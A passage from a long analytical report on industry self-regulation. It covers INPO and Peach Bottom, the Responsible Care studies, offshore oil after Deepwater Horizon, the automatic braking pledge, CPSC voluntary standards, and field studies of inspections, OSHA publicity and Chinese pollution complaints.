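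INPO had more influence on what happened next. The company treated the problem as one of bad operators at one plant. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of its board that any improvements would probably not last, because nothing fundamental had changed at headquarters. The plant received another rating of 5 that autumn. When INPO's inspectors reported more problems in October, the chief executive asked why they were telling him this when the company had just reorganised. In December the company refused to show INPO its investigation files, and gave way only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts.

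In his letter of January 11, 1988, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, while nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable for the failure. He also asked the company to send his criticisms to its insurer, the other utilities that owned shares in the plant, and the NRC, all of which could make the company's position worse.

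Austin resigned on February 3, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a local campaign group. In March the company announced that its chief executive, James Everett, would retire in April, as recorded in the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988). The co-owners sued that summer. The NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million, far less than the cost of the shutdown, which a company spokesman put at $300 million when the NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989.

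Peach Bottom gave INPO a reputation as a body that could end careers, but INPO's criticism changed little while the plant was earning money. Philadelphia Electric found INPO's opinion hard to ignore once the NRC had closed the plant and the company needed to convince outsiders that it had reformed.

### Why utilities accepted the inspections

The political scientist Joseph Rees took the title of his 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, from the institute's founding chairman. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, quotes the chairman as saying that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". After Three Mile Island, investors marked down the shares of electric utilities in general, and he concluded that an accident at any American reactor would harm the owners of all the others. Well-run utilities therefore helped to inspect badly run ones and lent them staff.

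Rees thought shared reputation was only part of the explanation. He described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", which could punish a utility that ignored its peers. Reactor owners also had less reason than most companies to hide good ideas from one another, because regulation limited competition between them.

By INPO's figures, the typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic emergency shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation doses and the industrial accident rate had each fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level.

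It is uncertain how much of this was due to INPO. All the utilities joined, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with, a problem that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note for such industry schemes in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and operators gained experience. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But such modelling depends on assumptions about how plants would have performed without INPO.

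High output is also an imperfect sign of safety, because a company can keep a reactor running by putting off inspections. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The owner had persuaded the NRC to let it delay the inspection that revealed the damage. INPO had by then been inspecting American plants for two decades, and it later called the event a defining moment for the industry.

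### What the public cannot see

Confidentiality makes it easier for a plant's staff to admit mistakes and for chief executives to criticise one another. INPO circulates lessons from its inspections, with the plant's name removed, but only on a private website, whereas NASA puts its anonymous reports of pilots' mistakes in a public database.

The Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group, asked the NRC for safety reports that INPO had given the agency on condition that they stay confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the NRC could withhold them. The court held that information a company gives the government voluntarily is exempt from disclosure if the company would not normally release it to the public. The judges reasoned that companies might otherwise stop providing it.

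That is a real risk, but the ruling leaves people who live near a reactor relying on others to tell them INPO's assessment of it. Even Pennsylvania had trouble finding out. In September 1988 the state ordered Philadelphia Electric and INPO to release their files on Peach Bottom. The company appealed and did not agree to give the state access until February 1989. Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism would give a public-interest group all the information the regulator has. INPO's system depends on keeping such groups out, so it gives up the pressure they could have put on Peach Bottom's owner between 1984 and 1987.

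### Responsible Care before outside checks

Chemical companies had a shared reputation too, and it was getting worse. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe how the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded by making Responsible Care, which had begun in Canada, a condition of membership.

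The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as preventing pollution, handling emergencies and running chemical processes safely. The codes specified what companies had to organise, but not the results they had to achieve. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the assessments, which no outsider had to check.

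Such a scheme invites free riding, in which a company benefits from the good name of a shared safety programme without bearing its costs. A non-member can do this by staying out while the industry's image improves, and a member can do it by signing the codes and changing little. Nash explains in *Industry Codes of Practice* that a trade association hesitates to discipline either kind because it depends on members' fees, and a company that dislikes the pressure can leave and still benefit from its lobbying. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, also limits the penalties the association can impose. One member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

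The association did become stricter. In 1996 it began giving the names of lagging companies to a committee of its board, which urged them to do more. Some of the companies reportedly resigned. In 2000 it decided to rank members from 1 to 191 on parts of their performance and circulate the list among them, much as INPO had long done with reactors. It said it had never expelled a member. Members could sometimes be tougher on their suppliers and distributors than the association was on members, because following some industry codes had become a condition of doing business with a member.

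### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using the Toxics Release Inventory for 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms, of which 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They gave a chemical more weight if companies had to report smaller spills of it as emergencies. A pound of arsenic, which had a reporting threshold of one pound, counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

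Large plants usually pollute more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. To allow for this, King and Lenox estimated the emissions of a typical plant of each size, in each branch of the industry and each year:

E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

Here s is the number of employees, and α, β₁ and β₂ are numbers fitted to the data. A plant's score was the difference between its actual emissions and E*, put on a standard scale. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants given more weight. The study measured how this average changed from one year to the next.

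The companies that joined were larger and better known than the rest, and they polluted more for their size and products. After 1990 members' scores improved by 0.045 a year less than non-members' scores. The gap is small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of the yearly changes, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce it. In a separate test on total emissions, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rose by about 2.

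The slower progress may only mean that members reported their emissions more carefully or had already made the cheapest cuts. King and Lenox therefore ran a second test that controlled for lasting differences between companies. Members again did worse, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. This test relied on only the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it had little power to detect an effect in either direction. The safest reading is that King and Lenox found no sign of a benefit and weak evidence of harm.

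Because companies choose whether to join, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Suppose Dow Chemical faces pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Membership then costs Dow less, because it must already make some of the cuts that members promise. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also enters the programme. The pressure in New Jersey should not otherwise affect pollution in Louisiana, so any change there is probably due to membership.

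The version published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. It found that members' plants had 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members, and 15.1% more relative to plant size. Pollution fell by about 4% a year across the whole sample, so membership set members' plants back by roughly four years of average progress.

This is stronger evidence of harm than King and Lenox had, but it depends on plants in the same company not affecting one another. If Dow had responded to the pressure in New Jersey by moving dirty production to Louisiana, the resulting pollution would have been wrongly attributed to Responsible Care. If Dow had copied cleaner equipment from one plant to the other, the true effect of membership would be worse than the estimate.

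King and Lenox suggest that joining a pollution programme might increase pollution because membership works as a kind of insurance. A company that can point to its commitments faces less criticism, and can then make less effort. Barnett and King's results fit this explanation. After Bhopal, an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies in the industry, but that harm decreased after Responsible Care began. If the programme reassured investors and the public while members lagged in cutting emissions, it reduced the pressure that had led the industry to create it.

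### Fewer accidents, perhaps

The same two economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a cut of 69%. It counted only accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

A simple comparison would suggest the opposite. Members' plants had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year and other plants had 1.12, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* But members may have had more dangerous plants to begin with. To allow for this, the economists used the share of a company's toxic emissions that federal air rules already required it to control. A company with a large share could join cheaply because it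 had to make those cuts anyway. Controls on air emissions should also do little to prevent explosions or falls.

The size of the benefit is doubtful. The estimate implies that without Responsible Care, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the actual rate at non-members' plants. The estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than most researchers prefer, and the study found no significant effect on fatal accidents. When the economists matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the benefit fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. This would still be worth having, and they valued the avoided losses at $180 million a year.

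Responsible Care could plausibly have reduced accidents without reducing pollution. An explosion costs a company money through damage, lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, whether or not the company belongs to a trade association. Managers can often prevent one by paying closer attention, and workers have good reason to help. Cutting emissions usually requires new equipment, and many of the chemicals in the inventory were unregulated, so a company that spent the money might gain nothing. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that the programme worked by directing senior managers' attention to safety, through self-audits, signed reports and meetings with other chief executives. On this account, peer pressure can help companies take measures that are already in their financial interest, but may not persuade them to spend money without a return.

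### What certification changed

From 2005 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, required its members to obtain certification from outside auditors, which removed one of the weaknesses critics had identified. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) compared accidents at 1,136 member and non-member plants before and after the change, using data from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically significant effect.

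Serious accidents are rare, so a study of this size could miss a moderate benefit. If the programme had already prevented many accidents, as the earlier study suggests, certification would also have had fewer left to prevent. But the result may reflect what the auditors checked. When the association first offered voluntary verification in 1994, the verifiers confirmed, for instance, that a company had a written plan for transport accidents, but did not judge whether the plan would work. The audit of Jensen Farms, the melon grower, had a similar limit.

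### An INPO for offshore oil

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting the largest offshore oil spill in American history. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill found that from 2004 to 2009 the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both.

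The commission put part of the blame on the American Petroleum Institute (API), which both wrote the industry's technical standards and lobbied for the industry. One industry representative said that API's safety standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator", which almost any operator could meet. The Interior Department had adopted many of these standards as federal rules, so the rules were weak too. There were no meaningful federal rules on cementing a well, even though the cement seals it. API had also led the opposition to a proposal that every company should have a complete safety management system. INPO, by contrast, does not lobby for or promote nuclear power, because it thinks doing so would damage its credibility.

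In August 2010, Claims Journal reported that the commission might propose an industry body modelled on INPO. William Reilly, its co-chairman, said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation. The commission argued that oil companies had the money for it and, after the spill, an obvious interest in one another's conduct. But Oil & Gas Journal pointed out that the industry was more fragmented than nuclear power, that rigs moved, and that companies drilled in many different ways. Oil companies also had more reason to worry about antitrust law and revealing secrets to competitors.

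In 2011 the industry created the Center for Offshore Safety, which shares information about incidents and good practice and accredits the firms that audit companies' safety systems. It is part of API, whose lobbying the commission considered incompatible with setting reliable standards. The government had made safety management systems compulsory in 2010, basing the rule on API's recommended practice, and in 2013 it also required independent auditors. The result was closer to the later version of Responsible Care than to INPO, though companies had a legal duty to comply.

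### How much the difference in sanctions explains

INPO had sanctions and Responsible Care did not, but other differences between the two industries could also explain why INPO succeeded and Responsible Care failed. King and Lenox lean towards sanctions as the explanation, suggesting that schemes like these may need penalties from "informed outsiders". But INPO also had only 26 utilities to watch in 2010, few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room, while the chemical industry had about 1,500 firms, most of them outside the association. Chemical companies competed with one another, while many utilities had local monopolies. No reactor could run without a federal licence, whereas much of the pollution that Responsible Care was meant to reduce was legal. Researchers compared Responsible Care's members with non-members, but no one can do the same for reactors, and INPO might look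 less impressive if they could.

Comparisons within a single company remove some of these differences. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was happening at his company's two reactors in Michigan but knew less about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio. The same managers and shareholders were responsible for both. Electric utilities also opposed regulation of the toxic ash from coal plants and offered a voluntary plan instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also runs reactors and belongs to INPO. The voluntary plan may have forestalled regulation of coal ash, which suggests that INPO's strength did not come from anything unusual about its member companies. The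 comparison still cannot separate the effect of INPO's sanctions from that of the NRC's sanctions or the public's greater fear of radiation.

New reactor companies may soon provide a better test. Dozens of them, many started by technology entrepreneurs, want to build small or unconventional reactors. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not settled how it would oversee very small reactors. But INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies outside its scheme and begun talks with another five.

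These companies differ from the utilities in some of the ways that chemical companies did. They are numerous, they compete, and they have designs to protect. Some also have less to fear from the NRC, because the Department of Energy authorises the reactors in the pilot programme. INPO accredits the training programmes that NRC rules require, so a company seeking an ordinary licence has a reason to deal with it. But in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an INPO executive said it was not yet clear what the institute would do in the pilot programme.

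The NRC is relying more on the industry to police itself. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended plans for fewer inspections, arguing that the industry's safety culture is strong, and calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO also wrote part of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (May 2026), the government's official account of American reactor safety. Peach Bottom is a reason for caution about this reliance, because INPO graded the plant accurately but its owner did not change course until the NRC shut it down. Insurers could put some of the missing pressure on the new companies, because they consult INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

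## Cars and household products: when a voluntary standard stands in for a rule

Until 1966, engineers at American carmakers wrote the industry's technical standards, and almost no federal rules required companies to follow them. Nearly 50,000 people a year were dying on the roads, and the industry mostly blamed drivers. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader argued that car design was killing people who could have survived. General Motors hired private detectives to look for damaging facts about Nader, and in March 1966 the company's president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee. The scandal brought the book far more publicity than its argument had. That September, with no votes against it in either house, Congress passed a law that allowed the government to set safety standards for cars. The law required officials to base the first ones on existing standards, so some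 of the industry's specifications soon became compulsory.

Fifty years later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces that law, chose a voluntary pledge over a rule for one of the most effective safety devices in decades.

### The braking pledge

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver has not. In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the American market promised to make it standard on virtually all new cars by September 2022 (IIHS, 2016). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, had brokered the pledge with NHTSA. The magazine Consumer Reports helped to monitor it, and regular updates showed each company's progress.

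The pledge set a low standard for automatic braking. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system qualified if it slowed the car by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car that brakes from 25 to 15 mph therefore passes, although it still hits the car in front with 36% of its original energy (energy rises with the square of speed, and 15²/25² = 0.36). The federal rule of 2024 is much stricter. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and must also detect pedestrians, whom the pledge did not cover, in daylight and darkness.

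The table shows the share of new cars with each of three features, from PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024). PARTS is a partnership in which carmakers share data with NHTSA. The figures cover nine companies with about 80% of the market. The 2023 figures include only cars built by July.

| Model year | Automatic braking | Pedestrian braking | Lane keeping |
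|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 2016 | 8.7% | 5.8% | 9.5% |
| 2017 | 25.3% | 19.0% | 24.6% |
| 2018 | 39.0% | 30.2% | 37.0% |
| 2019 | 56.3% | 48.8% | 49.6% |
| 2020 | 71.4% | 63.9% | 62.3% |
| 2021 | 80.0% | 73.4% | 69.3% |
| 2022 | 85.0% | 81.2% | 75.2% |
| 2023 | 94.0% | 91.9% | 86.3% |

PARTS calls the pledge "instrumental" in the rise of automatic braking, but the other two columns give reason to doubt that it caused most of that rise. Pedestrian braking and lane keeping (which steers a drifting car back into its lane) spread almost as fast, even though the pledge did not cover them. Cheaper sensors and carmakers' wish to win IIHS's safety awards, which take pedestrian detection into account, could have spread ordinary automatic braking too. But all three features can use the same camera, so the pledge may have made the other two cheap to add.

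The companies that had fallen behind provide better evidence that the pledge made a difference. Stellantis, which makes Jeep and Ram vehicles, had automatic braking on only 43% of its vehicles in 2021 and 96% a year later, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal*. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) shows General Motors going from 73% to 98% in the final year, and Porsche from 70% to 96%. It is unlikely that all three had planned to do this just before the deadline anyway. General Motors was much slower with its heaviest pickups and vans because the pledge set no separate target for them, and only 6% had the brakes by 2023.

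Automatic braking cut front-to-rear crashes by 49% in a study that matched equipment records with police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states, according to MITRE (2025), the research organisation that runs the PARTS partnership. The effect grew from 46% in 2015–2017 models to 52% in 2021–2023 models. NHTSA's *PARTS* reports that a separate analysis, which allowed for each vehicle's mileage, put the reduction at 50%. Pedestrian braking cut frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists by only 9%. Carmakers have a say in what the partnership studies, because every decision needs all members' agreement, but IIHS's own research had also found that automatic braking halves rear-end crashes.

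### The rule and the lawsuit

Congress ordered NHTSA to write a braking rule in 2021. The agency issued it in May 2024 and gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply. It estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. It also estimated that the rule would cost $354 million a year and produce net benefits of $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion over the vehicles' lifetimes.

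The carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked the agency to reconsider, won only small changes, and sued in January 2025. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report in French, gives the association's main argument, that carmakers could hardly meet the rule with available technology. The Trump administration took office three days after the suit and began to review the rule. In February the court put the case on hold at the government's request.

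On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the automatic emergency braking deadline from 2029 to September 2031. Its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, says that in preliminary tests current systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in poor light. The agency also worried that carmakers might be unable to certify some models in time and so be barred from selling them, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the extension "an unnecessary delay" (Perez 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The 2029 deadline stands until the agency makes the change final, although the press release's headline describes the extension as already made.

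If NHTSA's estimate of lives saved is right, the delay could lead to up to 720 more deaths over the time that two model years of cars stay on the road. The actual number would be lower because many cars will improve without the rule, and lower still if carmakers really cannot meet the rule by 2029.

### Years early or years late

IIHS credits the pledge with making the brakes standard years before any law required them. NHTSA made the comparison more carefully in its original estimate. SlashGear's *20 Automakers Commit To Auto-Braking Cars By 2022* reports that the agency expected the pledge to prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries, assuming a rule would have taken at least three years longer. That assumption was reasonable given the agency's record. Congress ordered it to write 22 rules between 2012 and 2015, and it had issued six by 2022, according to Land Line's *The case for pumping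 the brakes on truck mandates*.

Critics reply that the agency was slow partly because it had the pledge. Consumer groups petitioned for a compulsory rule in January 2016, two months before the pledge. NHTSA rejected the petition a year later and cited the pledge as one of its reasons, so the pledge helped forestall a rule, whether or not the carmakers intended it to. The European Union moved faster. It legislated in 2019 and made automatic braking compulsory on all new cars from July 2024 and pedestrian braking from July 2026, though at much lower speeds than the American rule covers.

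Both readings can be right, because they concern different braking systems. For basic systems, the pledge probably did better than any rule NHTSA would have written, and it nearly matched the European law even on pedestrians, thanks largely to IIHS's ratings. For systems that work at highway speeds and in the dark, the pledge did nothing directly, and the agency lost at least four years between refusing the petition and receiving its orders from Congress. It is hard to say how much harm that delay did, because a rule written in 2017 would probably have required much less than the 2024 rule and might then have been difficult to tighten.

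### A law that prefers voluntary standards

NHTSA chose to rely on the pledge, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency responsible for thousands of household products, often has no choice. Congress created the CPSC in 1972 and amended its statute in 1981. Since then, the agency has had to rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing a rule if compliance with the standard would eliminate or "adequately reduce" the risk and firms are also likely to comply substantially. The statute sets no percentage for either condition, and both must be met.

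This goes further than incorporation by reference, where the government turns the industry's text into law, because here a good enough standard means that the government issues no rule. If the standard is not good enough, the commission must still show that a rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs and that it has chosen the least burdensome requirement that would adequately reduce the risk. A court can overturn the rule if substantial evidence does not support these findings.

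Deference makes sense for a small agency with so many products to watch, and it spares firms that already behave well. But when a rule looks likely, an industry can try to avoid it by revising its standard. The commission then has to judge the new version before anyone knows how many injuries it prevents.

### Toys

In the summer of 2007, Mattel recalled about 1.5 million Fisher-Price toys, and another company recalled a similar number of Thomas the Tank Engine trains and parts, because Chinese factories had used lead paint. These were famous brands bought by parents, and toy sales depend heavily on Christmas. In September, the industry's trade association asked the government to make safety testing compulsory.

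Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act in 2008 by overwhelming majorities. The act made the industry's voluntary toy standard, ASTM F963, binding from February 2009, without requiring the Consumer Product Safety Commission to find the standard inadequate first. It also required independent laboratory testing of children's products. When ASTM revises the standard, the new edition becomes binding after 180 days unless the commission objects.

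Enforcement had failed, not the voluntary standard. Lead paint on toys had been illegal since 1978, and the recalled toys broke that rule, but the agency that enforced it had about 400 staff, down from nearly 1,000 in 1980. Congress cut the lead limit and added testing, which addressed the problem directly. The outcry over lead also led Congress to pass a long list of requirements on other hazards, such as magnets, which might otherwise have waited years for rules of their own.

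Big toy companies could easily accept the mandatory standard, since they mostly followed it already and their cheaper competitors now had to follow it too. Small workshops had much more trouble paying for the testing, and in 2011 Congress relaxed some of the requirements for them.

### Window-blind cords

Children can strangle in window blind cords within minutes, often in a room their parents think is safe. By the commission's count, about nine children under six die this way each year. Manufacturers issued their first voluntary standard in 1996 and revised it repeatedly, usually to address one more kind of cord, such as the loops at the end of pull cords and later the cords inside the blinds. In 2009 they had to recall about 50 million Roman shades and roll-up blinds.

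Parents and consumer groups wanted accessible cords eliminated. In 2013 they petitioned the commission for a rule, and it began work on one. In 2018 the industry changed its standard so that stock blinds, the ready-made ones that account for most sales, had to be cordless or keep their cords out of reach. Custom-made blinds could still have cords. Manufacturers argued that some customers, such as elderly or disabled people, needed them.

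The commission adopted two rules in November 2022. For stock blinds, it used a power Congress gave it in 2008 to treat products as hazardous if they lack certain safety features, and it took those features from the industry's standard. For custom blinds, it went beyond the industry's standard and had to make the full set of findings. The manufacturers challenged only the custom rule, and a federal appeals court in Washington struck it down in September 2023. The court held that the commission had not given the public a proper chance to comment on its data, had used the wrong data in weighing costs and benefits, and had no good basis for giving firms only six months to comply.

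None of these reasons was that the voluntary standard protected children well enough. Meanwhile, the industry had revised the standard again, and from June 2024 the standard no longer allowed free-hanging cords on custom blinds too. The campaign therefore got most of what it wanted without a rule, about 28 years after the first standard. The threat of a rule very likely helped, since the two largest changes came after the commission began writing one. But the commission cannot fine a company just for ignoring the part of the standard that covers custom blinds, and the old blinds are still hanging in people's homes.

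### Table saws

Table saws send more than 30,000 Americans to an emergency room each year, and about 4,000 of them lose one or more fingers. Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented a way to prevent most of these injuries. His saw passes a small electrical signal through the blade. Skin conducts electricity far better than dry wood, so touching the blade changes the signal, which triggers a spring that drives an aluminium block into the teeth. The blade stops in about five thousandths of a second, and the user usually gets only a nick.

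Gass offered the invention to the big toolmakers, who declined to license it. He founded his own company, SawStop, and in 2003 he and others petitioned the commission to require such protection on all table saws. The commission published a preliminary notice in 2011, a proposal in 2017 and a revised proposal in 2023.

Instead, the toolmakers added better blade guards to their voluntary standard in the late 2000s. But users often remove guards, and the commission found no clear fall in injuries afterwards. It estimated that a rule would have brought net benefits of more than $1 billion a year, because surgery and lost work cost far more than the device.

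The strongest objection to the rule concerned patents. SawStop held dozens of them, and when Bosch brought out a competing saw, SawStop went to the International Trade Commission and got its import blocked. A rule could have forced every manufacturer to buy from or pay the company that had asked for it. In 2024 SawStop offered to give up one important patent if the rule took effect, but competitors said other patents would still block them. In May 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and later that year the agency withdrew the proposed rule.

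### Which standards became law

Deaths and injuries do not explain the difference. Table saws maimed thousands of people a year and never got a rule, while few children had fallen ill from the toys recalled in 2007. But millions of parents learned within weeks that a toy at home might be poisonous, and they knew which company had sold it. Blind cords kill one child at a time, years apart in any one town. People can easily blame the parents for these deaths, and even more easily blame woodworkers for table saw injuries.

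The content of the rule seems to have mattered at least as much. Congress made the toy standard law with the industry's support, and the rule on stock blinds survived because it required what manufacturers were already doing. The rules on custom blinds and automatic braking required more than the industry had accepted, and both ended up in court. The table-saw proposal would have done the same.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission's statute usually requires it to make findings before it issues a safety rule. In 2008 Congress told the commission to turn the voluntary standards for cribs, strollers and other infant products into rules at least as strict, without making those findings. The commission, which spent 22 years on table saws, then issued more than 20 such rules, including one that ended the sale of drop-side cribs in 2011. It had a clear order from Congress and much less to prove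 in court. An order alone was not enough for automatic braking, where Congress left the auto safety agency to decide how well the brakes had to perform.

A law that copies the industry's standard changes little for the companies that already follow it, so most of its benefit comes from making the others comply. Such a law helped a good deal with imported toys, but it would have done almost nothing for table saw safety, because the industry's standard left out the one device that worked.

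## Measured effects of inspections, audits, publicity and complaints

When public anger, new rules and new standards arrive together after a disaster, industry histories cannot separate their effects. Five studies avoid this problem by comparing firms that came under an added pressure, more or less by chance, with firms that did not. Depending on the study, the pressure was an inspection, a press release, a complaint, an independent audit or a demanding customer. If the two groups were otherwise alike, a later difference between them shows the effect of that pressure.

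### Inspections chosen at random

Safety inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has been hurt or has complained. Inspected firms therefore tend to be more dangerous than others, and simply comparing the two groups would make inspections look useless. But California requires its workplace safety agency to choose some inspections at random.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Both groups faced the same law and fines. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs (what employers' insurance pays for injured workers' treatment and lost wages). This implies that the average injury cost about a fifth less,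 so inspections may have prevented a larger share of serious injuries than of minor ones.

The economists found no sign that inspected firms closed more often, lost sales, or cut jobs or wages. With about 400 firms in each group, they could have missed a small effect. The sample consisted of single-plant firms, according to Harvard's summary of the study, so the result may not apply to large companies.

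The 9% is the effect of an actual visit only, because firms in the comparison group also had to obey the law and knew that an inspector might visit them. The total effect of having an inspection agency is probably larger, but measuring it would require exempting some firms from inspection.

### A press release after a fine

In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began to publicise its larger fines. It was supposed to send a press release to local news outlets and trade publications whenever an inspection led to a fine above $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this threshold as a natural experiment. A firm fined slightly more than the threshold probably resembles one fined slightly less. OSHA has inspected and punished both, but only the first is likely to appear in the local paper.

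Johnson was mainly interested in the fined firm's neighbours, defined in Johnson's slides (2022) as workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. When OSHA later inspected them, it found 73% fewer violations if there had been a press release, according to JLC, a magazine for builders. Their workers also had fewer injuries. Johnson calculates that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

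The number is so large partly because a press release can influence every similar firm in the area, while an inspection mostly influences the firm inspected. It also depends on how many violations Johnson assumes an inspection deters, and would be smaller if inspections deter more than that. Press releases added to the effect of OSHA's inspections but could not replace them, because each release reports an inspection and a fine.

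The size of the effect is uncertain. One estimate in the online appendix to *Regulation by Shaming* compares the neighbours of firms on either side of the threshold, whether or not OSHA issued a press release. Neighbours of firms above it had 0.43 fewer violations per inspection, with a standard error of 0.25, which is consistent with anything from no effect to one about twice as large. The effect on the publicised firms themselves is even less clear. In an early draft, Johnson (2014) found that they seemed to comply better afterwards, but few were inspected again and most of the estimates were not statistically significant.

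A press release could influence neighbouring employers by reminding them that inspectors are active nearby. Johnson's evidence suggests another explanation: employers feared costly reactions from their own workers. If so, publicity should work best where workers are organised and read local news. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the decline of unions and local newspapers may have weakened this kind of publicity. Johnson suggests studying whether social media could take the newspapers' place.

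### Complaints on Chinese social media

Chinese regulators know which large factories break pollution limits because automatic monitors record hourly emissions at 24,620 plants, which produce more than three-quarters of the country's industrial emissions. The government publishes the readings, yet about a third of these plants broke a limit at least once in 2019. When a citizen complains about one of these violations, officials already know about the pollution and learn only that someone is unhappy about it.

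*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such complaints make a difference. The researchers randomly divided all the monitored plants into public, private and control groups and ran the experiment from May to December 2020. When a plant in the public group broke a limit, a volunteer posted a complaint on Weibo, a platform similar to Twitter, and tagged the local environmental regulator. When a plant in the private group broke one, a volunteer sent the regulator a direct message, used a government website or hotline, or telephoned the plant. The volunteers made 2,941 complaints, with much the same content in the public and private groups. They did nothing about violations in the control group.

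On an average day, 0.94% of control plants broke a limit. Private complaints reduced this rate by 24% and public complaints by 62%. In the public group, the sulphur dioxide concentration in plants' emissions fell by 12.2%, and a standard measure of water pollution fell by 3.7%. Both changes in the private group were too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all the improvement came from plants that had broken limits in the weeks before the experiment. The improvement probably cost little, because most large plants already had the equipment they needed and sometimes turned it off to save energy.

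The complaint's visibility mattered so much because other citizens can see a public post and join in, which makes it a warning of possible protest in a way that a private message is not. Local officials told the researchers that they had to balance their political superiors' demand for economic growth, which encouraged them to go easy on important companies, against the risk of a protest, which could end an official's career.

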